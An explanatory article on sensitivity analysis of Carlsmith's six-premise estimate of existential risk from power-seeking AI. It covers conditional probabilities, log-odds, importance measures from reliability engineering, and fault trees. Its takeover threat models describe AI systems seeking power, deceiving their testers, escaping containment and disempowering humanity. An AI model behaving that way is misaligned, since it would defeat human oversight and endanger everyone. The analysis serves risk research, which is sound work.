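# Sensitivity analysis of existential risk estimates built from several premises

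## Existential risk estimates built from several premises

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs. Engineers and economists use it on models whose inputs they can often measure, but in the study of existential risk, roughly the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover, most inputs are judgements. Because there are no past cases of such a catastrophe to count, researchers often split it into steps, assign a probability to each step and multiply the probabilities. Sensitivity analysis then shows how much the final number changes when someone changes a step's probability, increases the uncertainty about it or revises the list of steps.

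In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith (2021) estimated the risk from one route to catastrophe by dividing it into six premises. On this route, AI systems pursue objectives that nobody intended and take power from humans. Each premise is a step in the argument, and its probability assumes that all the earlier steps are true. Carlsmith used numbers because he thought they would tell readers more about his views than a phrase like "significant risk", and give them more to disagree with. He also asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative.

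### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is usually defined as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020). Extinction is the obvious case. Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form, so people could live through an existential catastrophe.

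Extinction alone would also make a poor definition because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe. Hilary Greaves makes this point in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and says the catastrophe lies in dying out early. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. He later added the word "premature" to his definition.

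An estimate of existential risk depends partly on how existential catastrophe is defined. Carlsmith loosely follows Ord and counts any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. A world where humans survive but have permanently lost control to AI systems might or might not meet that definition, so he needs a separate premise, with its own probability, for whether it does. A forecaster interested only in extinction would have to replace that premise and would get a different total from the same opinions about AI.

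### Why later probabilities depend on earlier ones

A two-step example shows how the multiplication works. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith describes a boat heading down a river, an example from the researcher Katja Grace. The passenger is 80% confident that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, she thinks it is 10% likely to be big enough to kill her and 90% likely to be small enough to survive. Her probability of dying is therefore 80% × 10% = 8%.

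The 10% is a conditional probability, which applies only if the waterfall exists. If somebody asks the passenger how likely it is that a big waterfall lies ahead, without assuming that any waterfall exists, she should answer 8%. That figure already accounts for her doubt about whether there is a waterfall, so multiplying it by the 80% to get 6.4% would count the same doubt twice.

For two events A and B, the rule is that the probability of both equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Applying it repeatedly to a longer list gives the chain rule:

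P = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first premise, p₂ the probability of the second given the first, and pₙ the probability of the last given all the others. The rule is exact even when the premises depend on one another, provided that each probability is conditional on all the premises before it. This is hard to do in practice because a forecaster has to imagine a world in which several things she doubts have already come true.

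### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

The chain rule fits a conjunctive model, in which the catastrophe occurs only if every listed condition holds. In a disjunctive model, any one of several routes is enough to cause it. The entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's argument as an example of the first and cites the AI researcher Nate Soares for the second.

A conjunctive estimate can be no higher than the probability of its least likely condition, while a disjunctive estimate can be no lower than the probability of its most likely route. For example, if three independent events each have a probability of 10% and the catastrophe needs all three, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If any one of them is enough, its probability is 1 minus the chance that none happens, which is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 27.1%, 271 times as high.

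Real risks mix conjunctive and disjunctive structures. A disaster might happen if A and B both occur, or if C occurs alone. Even a purely conjunctive argument can be restated disjunctively, because a catastrophe that needs six conditions won't happen if any one of them fails. Carlsmith restates his argument this way in an appendix, listing six ways for things to turn out well, and estimates about a 95% chance of avoiding the scenario.

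### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model the world accurately enough to represent what gaining power over humans would achieve. All six premises have a deadline of 2070, which he chose so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

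| Premise | In plain words | Credence, given all earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
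| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | The loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A credence is a degree of belief that someone expresses as a probability. Written out in full, the multiplication is

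0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1% by 2070.

Carlsmith bases his credences on different kinds of reasons. The 65% on timelines is his own forecast, informed by other work at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He does not argue for it, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He puts 80% on incentives because he expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many of the tasks people want AI to do. He leaves 20% mainly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do those tasks instead.

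Carlsmith assigns a probability of 40% to the premise about alignment difficulty. He is unsure how hard it would be to build safe systems and how that compares with building unsafe ones. Safe systems are hard to build because developers who select systems by their measurable behaviour do not directly control or understand the resulting objectives. But the premise also requires unsafe systems to look good enough to deploy, and Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many of them unless they actively deceive their testers.

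Carlsmith's 65% estimate for the fourth premise, that trillion-dollar failures will occur, assumes strong incentives and hard alignment. He writes that under these assumptions the probability of failures on this scale "goes up a lot", since people are then probably building dangerous systems that some of them will be tempted to use. His estimate would be lower without these assumptions. The remaining 35% rests largely on smaller accidents that serve as warnings, and on the strong interest that companies and governments have in avoiding mistakes of this size.

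He stresses that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the disempowerment of humanity, though he thinks a world that had suffered that much damage would be in serious trouble. He says he has not thought very much about the last premise.

The running product also shows where the other 95% of the probability goes. *AI probability trees*, a summary of the report, divides that probability among possible worlds. In 35% of cases, nobody can build APS systems by 2070. In another 13%, they can be built but the incentives are missing, and in 31%, alignment is less difficult than the third premise claims. High-impact failures never occur in 7%, and in 8% they occur but do not disempower humanity. In well under 1%, humanity is disempowered but the result is not a catastrophe. The argument therefore fails at the first or third premise in about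 two thirds of all cases.

The 5.1% is the probability that all six premises are true. Carlsmith accepts that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if a premise is false, for instance if somebody built such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like that.

Carlsmith has since abandoned the 5.1% total. In May 2022 he added a note to the report putting his estimate above 10%, and the 2023 essay explains why. If the overall risk is 5.1%, and there is a 65% chance that APS systems will be possible, then the risk once they are possible is 5.1% ÷ 65%, or about 8%. He would then be 92% sure that things would be fine, even when faced with machines that surpass humans in science, strategy and persuasion. On reflection he expected to be more frightened than that. Neither the note nor the essay gives new values for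 the six premises, so a reader cannot tell which of them he changed, or whether he revised only the total.

For this reason the 2021 credences remain the ones to analyse. They are the best documented set of their kind, although the 65% is too old to use as a current forecast of AI progress. Carlsmith gives a reason for nearly every number, and *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) records that both the reviewers of his report and a panel of forecasters with strong track records answered nearly the same survey. Other researchers have built on the premises too, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its own claims to them. Some critics object to multiplying so many stages, and Carlsmith lists several of their worries himself.

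### Probability, odds and log-odds

Comparing changes in different premises by percentage points can be misleading. Raising one premise's probability from 40% to 44% and another's from 95% to 99% both add four points, but the second is a much larger shift in opinion because it cuts the chance that the premise is false from one in 20 to one in 100.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise is equivalent to odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19, or 19 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94. Log-odds are zero at 50% and symmetric around it, so 5% has log-odds of about −2.94. They have no upper or lower limit. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, in this case 19/20, or 95%.

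On the log-odds scale, the step from 95% to 99% is about 1.65 units, ten times the step from 40% to 44% (0.16). Log-odds are therefore a good measure of how much someone would have to change her mind. The chain rule still requires multiplying the probabilities themselves.

### Uncertainty, sensitivity and what "dominates" means

Carlsmith reports that his overall estimate ran from about 1% to about 40% when he entered low-end and then high-end values for his premises. He calls these sensitivity tests, but many modellers would call them uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely a result varies. Sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause the variation. The range from 1% to 40% doesn't show this, because one very uncertain premise or six moderately uncertain ones could produce it.

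Saying that one input is responsible for an estimate can mean more than one thing. Someone who says alignment difficulty "dominates" Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1% may mean that a small change in its 40% credence would move the estimate more than the same change in any other premise's credence. Anyone can check this from the six credences and the rule that combines them, without knowing how sure Carlsmith was of each.

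She may instead mean that doubt about alignment difficulty accounts for most of the spread in the result. To test this, she needs a range for every premise as well as a best guess. A premise that nobody seriously disputes adds little to the spread, even if changing it would greatly change the result.

Or she may mean that work on alignment would reduce the risk more than work on anything else. That depends on facts not included in the six credences, such as how far a realistic effort could lower each probability and what that effort would cost. The dominant premise can differ across these three senses, so evidence that alignment difficulty dominates in one sense does not establish that it dominates in another.

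## How a small change in one premise moves the result

If a reader accepts five of Carlsmith's six credences and doubts the other, how far her estimate moves from 5.1% depends on which premise she doubts. How much each premise seems to matter also depends on how she measures the change in her credence. For small changes of equal size, alignment difficulty matters about 2.4 times as much as the catastrophe premise if she measures in percentage points, exactly as much if she measures proportionally, and about twelve times as much if she measures in log-odds.

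### Three local measures

Let pᵢ stand for the probability of any one premise and P for the product of all six. If the other five probabilities stay fixed, P equals pᵢ times a constant, and the constant is the product of those five. This constant is the local sensitivity, or derivative:

dP/dpᵢ = P/pᵢ

For alignment difficulty, the other five probabilities multiply to 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.128. Each percentage point added to this premise adds about 0.128 of a point to the result, so adding ten points raises the result from 5.1% to 6.4%. For incentives the slope is 0.064, and adding ten points raises the result only to 5.8%. The premises with the lowest probabilities have the steepest slopes because leaving out the smallest factor leaves the largest product. The result is linear in each premise, so the same slope applies to large changes, as long as only one premise changes.

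Elasticity compares proportions instead of points. It is the slope multiplied by pᵢ/P, which gives

(P/pᵢ) × (pᵢ/P) = 1

for every premise, whatever its value. Cutting alignment difficulty by a tenth, from 40% to 36%, brings the result down to 4.6%. So does cutting incentives by a tenth, from 80% to 72%.

To get the slope in log-odds, one more step is needed. A small change in a premise's log-odds changes its probability by pᵢ(1−pᵢ) times as much. Multiplying this by the ordinary slope gives

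(P/pᵢ) × pᵢ(1−pᵢ) = P(1−pᵢ)

The factor 1−pᵢ is the probability that the premise is false. When it is small, even a sizeable shift in the premise's log-odds barely changes the result. Because 1−pᵢ changes with pᵢ, using it as the slope is accurate only for small shifts.

| Premise | Credence | Slope, P/pᵢ | Result after adding ten points | Elasticity | Log-odds slope, P(1−pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
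| Timelines | 65% | 0.079 | 5.9% | 1 | 0.018 |
| Incentives | 80% | 0.064 | 5.8% | 1 | 0.010 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.128 | 6.4% | 1 | 0.031 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 0.079 | 5.9% | 1 | 0.018 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.128 | 6.4% | 1 | 0.031 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 0.054 | 5.4% (stops at 100%) | 1 | 0.003 |

### Which measure to use

The three measures disagree because changes that are equal on one can be unequal on another. One percentage point is a larger share of 40% than of 95%, but it is a smaller change in log-odds at 40% than at 95%. Chan and Darwiche (2014), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, say that a change in the result can likewise count as small in absolute terms, in relative terms or in its odds.

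The ordinary slope is useful to a reader who would give a premise a different probability. Someone who puts alignment difficulty at 55% instead of 40%, for example, can multiply the extra 15 points by the slope of 0.128 and add 1.9 points to the total. Elasticity is more useful for proportional changes, such as a policy that would cut a premise's probability by a fifth, though policies aimed at premises with equal elasticities are not necessarily equally good.

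The log-odds slope is the right measure of how evidence about a premise changes the result. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is twice as likely if a premise is true as if it is false doubles the odds of the premise, whatever they were before. Doubling the odds of alignment difficulty raises its probability from 40% to 57% and the result from 5.1% to 7.3%. Evidence of the same strength raises the catastrophe premise from 95% to 97.4% and the result only to 5.3%. Carlsmith says he hasn't thought very much about the catastrophe premise, but moderate evidence about it would change his total little. A strong argument that a world run by AI systems would be a good one could change it more. If the argument lowered the premise to 50%, the result would fall to 2.7%.

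The effect of a small change in a probability can depend on whether the change is made in percentage points or in log-odds. Pathfinder, a program that diagnosed diseases of the lymph system, used probabilities supplied by an expert. Ng and Abramson (2013), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, added random noise to those probabilities and tested the program on 60 cases with known diagnoses. The original version got 98.3% right. Accuracy fell to 78.0% when they added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points directly to the probabilities, but only to 96.3% when they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds. Near 50%, the two kinds of noise are about the same size, but near 0% or 100% the log-odds noise is much smaller in percentage points. The scale may not explain the whole difference, because in the log-odds version they also left probabilities of exactly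 0 or 1 unchanged.

In Carlsmith's model, thinking in percentage points is most misleading when a premise has a low probability. None of his own credences is below 40%, but a sceptic might give a premise 1%. Raising that to 2%, a change of one percentage point, would double her overall risk estimate.

In a chain of premises, the result also never moves by more percentage points than the premise did, because each slope is a product of probabilities and can't exceed 1. Some other models can amplify a change. Chan and Darwiche describe a network that estimates whether someone has tampered with a fire alarm, given a report of people leaving the building and no sign of smoke. The network puts the probability of tampering at 50%. Raising the initial probability of tampering by 1.6 points, from 2% to 3.6%, raises the answer by 15 points, to 65%. The network amplifies the change because its calculation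 divides by the small probability of the evidence, a step that Carlsmith's multiplication doesn't include.

Even this example looks less dramatic in log-odds, where the initial probability and the answer both move by about 0.62. Chan and Darwiche prove that changing one probability in such a network never moves the log-odds of the result further than the log-odds of that probability, however the network is arranged. In a chain, for small changes, the log-odds of the result move (1−pᵢ)/(1−P) times as far as those of the premise. Raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 50% shifts its log-odds by 0.41 and those of the result by 0.24.

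### Errors in several premises compound

The single-premise figures stop being reliable once several premises move together. If Carlsmith's credences were all ten points lower, the estimate would be

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 ≈ 1.6%

If they were all ten points higher, with the catastrophe premise stopping at 100%, it would be

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 12.7%

The high figure is almost eight times the low one, even though no premise moved by more than ten points in either direction. Adding up the six separate effects gives 10.2% instead of the correct 12.7% when the premises are raised, and an impossible probability slightly below zero when they are lowered.

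Changes to several premises compound because the premises are multiplied together. If someone overstates each of six premises by the same factor, her total is too high by that factor raised to the sixth power. Multiplying the odds of every premise by about 1.43 is enough to double the total, yet it changes the credences only from 65% to 73%, from 80% to 85%, from 40% to 49% and from 95% to 96%. Few people could say with confidence which set of credences better described their beliefs.

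Small errors in the premises change the result greatly only if they point in the same direction. If the probabilities for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty rise by ten points while the other three fall by ten, the result is 4.7%, close to where it started. A general bias is therefore more dangerous than independent mistakes. Someone who is anxious about AI, or who dislikes giving high probabilities to anything, may shift all six answers the same way. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations came to mind. Shifting every premise by about ten points is enough to produce most of that range.

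### How far one premise can raise the result

No premise can exceed 100%, so raising a premise with probability pᵢ can multiply the result by at most 1/pᵢ. Setting either alignment difficulty or disempowerment to 100% multiplies the result by 2.5, to 12.8%. Setting either timelines or high-impact failures to 100% gives 7.9%, while doing so for incentives gives 6.4% and for the catastrophe premise 5.4%.

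There is no corresponding limit on the way down. A single premise at zero takes the whole product to zero, which makes life easier for an optimist than for a pessimist. To reach a negligible estimate, a critic of Carlsmith needs one convincing objection to one premise. Someone who believes that the risk is 50% has much more to argue. Even if she makes alignment difficulty, disempowerment and timelines all certain, she only reaches

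0.80 × 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 49.4%

These are the two lowest credences and one of the next lowest, so no other choice of three would raise her estimate more. She must disagree with Carlsmith about at least four of his premises, or believe in routes to catastrophe that his premises leave out.

The ceiling also limits how surprised anyone should be when a premise comes true. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the 2023 essay with the waterfall example, Carlsmith gives a rule for consistent beliefs. The probability a person assigns to her credence in something later growing x times should be no more than 1/x. For example, she should think it at most 50% likely that her credence will double, and at most 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

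Carlsmith's 2021 numbers fit this rule exactly. Carlsmith gave the timelines premise a 65% chance of being true. If it proves true, the 5.1% estimate would be multiplied by 1/0.65, or 1.54, and rise to 7.9%. If it proves false, the estimate would fall to zero. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by probability, is 0.65 × 7.9%, or the original 5.1%. A rise to 7.9% after APS systems arrive would therefore not show an error in the 2021 estimate, which already included a 65% chance of that rise.

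### Updating timelines and incentives to 2026

AI progress bears most directly on the premises about timelines and incentives. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems either did not plan in the relevant sense or lacked strategic awareness. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, planned its moves but had no model of anything beyond the board. He thought it unclear whether GPT-3, a language model, planned at all. He gave a 65% probability to APS systems by 2070, at a time when related forecasts varied widely. The median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus was a 54% chance of parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040. In a 2017 survey, the median expert gave either a 3% or a 10% chance of the full automation of labour by 2066, depending on how the researchers asked the question.

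By late 2026 the leading AI systems work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks. They have solved open problems in mathematics, and companies sell such agents widely. Whether any of them already counts as an APS system depends on how strictly one reads the definition. A system has to outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power and automate those tasks almost fully. For strategic awareness, it should be able to work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. It must also use that understanding when it makes plans, and a fluent answer to a question about such situations does not show whether it does.

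This dispute has little effect on the estimate. The premise requires only that APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070, so someone who thinks today's systems fall short can still be nearly certain of it. Raising the probability of the timelines premise from 95% to 100% moves the result from 7.5% to 7.9%.

The spread of AI agents is also evidence about incentives. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of specialised systems might do the work instead, and he took the AI systems of 2021 as a possible clue that planning and strategic awareness would not matter much economically. The market for agents now suggests that they do matter. He also defines incentives broadly. If the cheapest way to make a useful system also makes it an APS system, he counts that as an incentive to build APS systems, even if buyers would be just as happy with something safer. Several simple systems can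 also form an APS system together. He imagines a company automating its chief executive's job with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts earnings and another that checks whether a plan is legal. The combination pursues the company's goals even though none of the systems does so alone.

None of this proves that people will have strong incentives to build systems with all three APS properties, and some buyers may prefer narrower tools. But suppose someone grants both premises completely. The estimate becomes

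0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%

With both premises at 95%, the estimate is 8.9%. Progress in capabilities and deployment can therefore almost double the 2021 estimate through these two premises, but no more. To reach the revised total of more than 10% that Carlsmith announced in May 2022, at least one of the other four credences has to rise too, unless the percentage point or two that he would add for scenarios outside the premises makes up the difference.

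The other four credences are already conditional on the timelines and incentives premises being true, so they should change only if how AI has progressed provides further evidence about those four premises.

An earlier arrival of APS systems may well change the estimate for alignment difficulty. When Carlsmith explained his 40%, he noted that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling what AI systems want. If APS systems arrive within a few years, much of that time is gone, and this reason for optimism weakens. But researchers can now study capable systems directly, and their findings could make alignment look easier or harder. An early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 in which high-impact failures and disempowerment could happen.

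Alignment difficulty matters more than the remaining doubt about timelines. With the timelines and incentives premises both set to 100%, raising alignment difficulty to 60% gives 14.8%. Lowering it to 20% gives 4.9%, so someone who is sure that powerful AI agents are coming could still end up with a slightly lower estimate than Carlsmith's in 2021.

### Importance measures from reliability engineering

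Reliability engineers used similar measures long before anyone applied them to AI. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of how basic events such as a stuck valve or a failed pump combine to cause a "top event" such as damage to a reactor core. They score each basic event by how much it matters to the top event. In Carlsmith's model, the top event is existential catastrophe, and the basic events are the premises coming true.

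Haugen and Rausand give the standard formulas in *Importance of Basic Events*. In these formulas, Q is the probability of the top event, Q(1ᵢ) is its probability if basic event i has happened, and Q(0ᵢ) is its probability if event i has not happened.

| Measure | Formula | In a chain of premises | Alignment difficulty | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum's measure | Q(1ᵢ) − Q(0ᵢ) | P/pᵢ | 0.128 | 0.054 |
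| Risk achievement worth | Q(1ᵢ) / Q | 1/pᵢ | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| Risk reduction worth | Q / Q(0ᵢ) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Fussell-Vesely | Probability that at least one minimal cut set containing i has occurred, given the top event | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Birnbaum's measure, which Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the ordinary slope. Making a premise certain raises the result to P/pᵢ, and making it false lowers the result to zero, so the difference is P/pᵢ, the same as the slope. Haugen and Rausand note that the measure does not depend on the event's own probability, which they say some may regard as a weakness. The slope for alignment difficulty would be 0.128 whether Carlsmith had put the premise at 40% or at 4%. Haugen and Rausand suggest using the measure to plan research. Analysts can start with rough numbers, calculate the measure for each event and then look for better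 data on the events that score highest.

Risk achievement worth is the 1/pᵢ ceiling, the factor by which the estimate rises if premise i becomes certain. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined it, along with risk reduction worth, in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They recommended using risk reduction worth to choose the improvements that would lower risk most, and risk achievement worth to choose the parts that most need maintenance to keep risk from rising. A safety valve that almost never fails can have a very high achievement worth, because risk could rise greatly if it were certain to fail. Carlsmith's premises all have probabilities of at least 40%, so none has an achievement worth above 2.5.

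The Fussell-Vesely measure uses minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the top event. A chain has only one, which contains all six premises. If the catastrophe in the model has happened, all six premises must have come true, so every premise scores 1. Removing any one of them removes the whole modelled risk. Risk reduction worth can't separate the premises either. Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, give the relation between the two as

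risk reduction worth = 1 / (1 − Fussell-Vesely)

As Fussell-Vesely approaches 1, risk reduction worth grows without limit.

Nuclear engineers' thresholds show how poorly these scores transfer to a single chain. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), describes applications that put a component in the highest risk category if its Fussell-Vesely score is above 0.1. All six of Carlsmith's premises score ten times that. A component can also qualify with a Fussell-Vesely score above 0.005 and a risk achievement worth above 2. The achievement worth requirement does separate the premises, since only alignment difficulty and disempowerment meet it. But the committee calls the choice of what counts as important "somewhat arbitrary", and says that nobody knows how these thresholds relate to the frequency of core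 damage.

The committee also warns against scoring components only one at a time, because several components can matter together even if none matters individually. Timelines and incentives are a mild example of this. Their achievement worths are 1.54 and 1.25, both below the threshold of 2, but making both certain multiplies the risk by 1.92.

It also warns that an incomplete risk assessment distorts every score. Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for scenarios his premises don't cover, and including this risk changes the scores. If the extra risk is two points and none of it depends on strong incentives, the total is 7.1%, and the Fussell-Vesely score for incentives falls from 1 to about 0.72.

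## Finding the critical path when there are several routes to catastrophe

Carlsmith's six premises describe a single route to catastrophe, so the risk in his model falls to zero if any one of them is false. When a model has several routes, blocking one may leave another open, and a premise that several routes share can matter more than any premise that belongs to only one. An analyst can find out which premises matter most by drawing the routes as a tree and looking for the critical path, the route most likely to lead to catastrophe.

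### Fault trees, event trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree starts from the catastrophe and works backwards to its causes. Gates connect each event to the events below it. An AND gate works like a conjunctive model, in which all the lower events must happen, and an OR gate works like a disjunctive model, in which any one of them is enough.

An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a nuclear reactor losing its coolant, and splits wherever a safety system or operator could succeed or fail. Each branch is a different way for the accident to unfold (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Dividing Carlsmith's probability into seven possible worlds, from no APS systems by 2070 to existential catastrophe, produces an event tree with a fork at each premise. A fault tree would show only the combination of events that ends in catastrophe.

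Each minimal cut set in a fault tree is one route to the top event. Suppose a house is destroyed if a fire starts and the sprinklers fail, or if the gas main explodes. This tree has two minimal cut sets, one containing the fire and the sprinkler failure and the other containing only the explosion. A fire together with an explosion would also destroy the house, but that set isn't minimal because the explosion is enough on its own. Ruling out the top event requires preventing at least one event in every minimal cut set, so better sprinklers aren't enough if the gas main can still explode.

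### Independent routes

If the routes are independent and route j has probability qⱼ, humanity escapes only if none of them happens. The probability of catastrophe is therefore

P = 1 − Π(1 − qⱼ)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the routes together. The slope for one route is

dP/dqⱼ = (1 − P)/(1 − qⱼ)

which is the probability that none of the other routes happens. Closing a route helps only in worlds where no other route would have caused the catastrophe anyway.

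When all the routes are unlikely, the total risk is close to the sum of their probabilities, and raising one route's probability raises the total by almost as much. Two independent routes of 5% each give a total of 9.75%, and closing one leaves 5%, about half the risk. If the routes are unequal, closing the largest lowers the total most. Independent routes of 8% and 1% give a total of 8.9%, which falls to 1% if the larger is closed and to 8% if the smaller is closed.

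When routes are likely, closing one leaves most of the risk in place. Two independent routes of 90% each give a total risk of 99%, and closing one still leaves 90%. Each percentage point taken off one route lowers the total by only 0.1 points, so reducing that route from 90% to 80% lowers the total to 98%. Closing the second route as well as the first would remove the remaining 90 points. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain for several separate reasons should therefore expect little from a plan that deals with one of them, unless other people are dealing with the rest.

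The log-odds slope is qⱼ(1−P) for a route and P(1−pᵢ) for a premise in a chain. Evidence of a given strength therefore moves the total most when it concerns the most likely route or, in a chain, the least likely premise.

This assumes that the routes are independent. If two 5% routes always happened together, the total risk would be 5% and closing one would not reduce it. If they could never happen together, the total would be 10% and closing either would halve it.

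### Two routes that share a premise

Routes often depend on the same premise. Suppose premise C has a probability of 50%. If C is true, route A leads to catastrophe with a probability of 20% and route B with a probability of 10%, independently of each other. C might be the arrival of APS systems, A the systems seizing power on their own, and B a group of people using them to seize it. With these invented numbers, the total is

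0.50 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.50 × 0.28 = 14%

The minimal cut sets are A and C, with a probability of 10%, and B and C, with a probability of 5%. The importance measures from reliability engineering barely distinguished the premises in Carlsmith's chain, but here they give the premises different scores.

| Premise | Probability | Total after halving it | Birnbaum's measure (slope) | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth | Fussell-Vesely |
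|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, shared | 50% | 7% | 0.28 | 2.0 | infinite | 1 |
| A, given C | 20% | 9.5% | 0.45 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| B, given C | 10% | 12% | 0.40 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.36 |

Halving C reduces the risk most, by 25 percentage points compared with ten for A and five for B, because C lies on both routes. But C also has the smallest slope of the three, so it is the least useful premise to lower by a fixed amount. Lowering C by ten points would leave the risk at 11.2%, compared with 10% for B and 9.5% for A. Whether the shared premise is the most important therefore depends on whether a realistic effort would cut the premises' probabilities by similar proportions or by similar numbers of points.

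Risk achievement worth is the same for A and B, because making either one certain raises the total to 50%, the probability of C. The Fussell-Vesely scores of A and B add up to more than 1 because both routes occur in about 7% of the modelled catastrophes. In those cases, stopping A alone would not have prevented the catastrophe. The formula that links Fussell-Vesely to risk reduction worth doesn't account for this overlap, so it would give A a risk reduction worth of 3.5 instead of 2.8.

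A shared premise also makes it wrong to combine the two routes with the formula for independent ones. For routes of 10% and 5%, the formula gives 14.5%, which is only slightly too high. But if A and B each had a probability of 90%, the formula would give 69.8% instead of the correct 49.5%. The total can't exceed 50%, because both routes require C, which has a probability of 50%.

### A procedure for larger trees

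The same calculation works for a tree of any size:

1. Write down the catastrophe and its direct causes, and choose the gate that connects them. Do the same for each cause until every event at the bottom is one that somebody can estimate.
2. List the minimal cut sets. Working down from the top, put all the inputs of an AND gate into the same set, and give each input of an OR gate its own set. Delete any set that contains the whole of another.
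3. Calculate the probability of each set with the chain rule. The most likely set is the critical path.
4. Set each premise to zero in turn and recalculate the whole tree, to find premises that matter because they lie on several routes.
5. Close the critical path and repeat, because a different route will now be the largest.

Setting each premise to zero can show that the most valuable premise to remove is not on the critical path found in the previous step. Suppose a tree has three minimal cut sets. Premises E (30%) and F (20%) form one, with a probability of 6%. Premise G (40%) forms the other two, one with H (10%) and one with I (10%), each with a probability of 4%. The total probability is 13.1%, and the critical path is E with F, the most probable set. Removing E or F lowers the total to 7.6%, but removing G lowers it to 6%.

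### A fault tree for artificial superintelligence

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree for one kind of AI disaster. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than humans. It then gains enough power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe.

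Six conditions must all hold for catastrophe to occur, as with Carlsmith's premises. Superintelligence has to be achievable through self-improvement, somebody has to build a seed AI, and containment has to fail. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals must also fail, the AI must not develop safe goals by itself, and it must not be deterred from acting.

Further down, the tree has many OR gates. A seed AI could be a system with human-level general intelligence, a specialist that is good only at AI research, a design based partly on the human brain, or a complete brain emulation. A review board that stopped every brain-emulation project would leave the other routes open. The AI can also end up without safe goals because nobody tries to provide them, the theory is wrong, the code contains an error, or an adversary interferes.

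Barrett and Baum could not decide whether some of the gates should be AND or OR, so they labelled them "AND/OR?". One of these gates connects the failures of four kinds of safety measure that developers might build in before the AI starts improving itself: safe goals, goals that stay stable, openness to further training, and anything else. If any one measure is enough for safety, the AI becomes unsafe only when all four fail, so the gate should be AND. It should be OR if safety needs all four, because a single failure then makes the AI unsafe.

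Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, but an example shows how much the choice between an AND gate and an OR gate matters. If each of four measures fails independently with a probability of 50%, the AND gate, which requires all of them to fail, gives 6.25%, and the OR gate, which requires only one to fail, gives 93.75%. An analyst would have to raise every failure probability to about 98% to get the higher figure from the AND gate. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate its own probability, and they name the combination of measures needed for safe goals as a key uncertainty.

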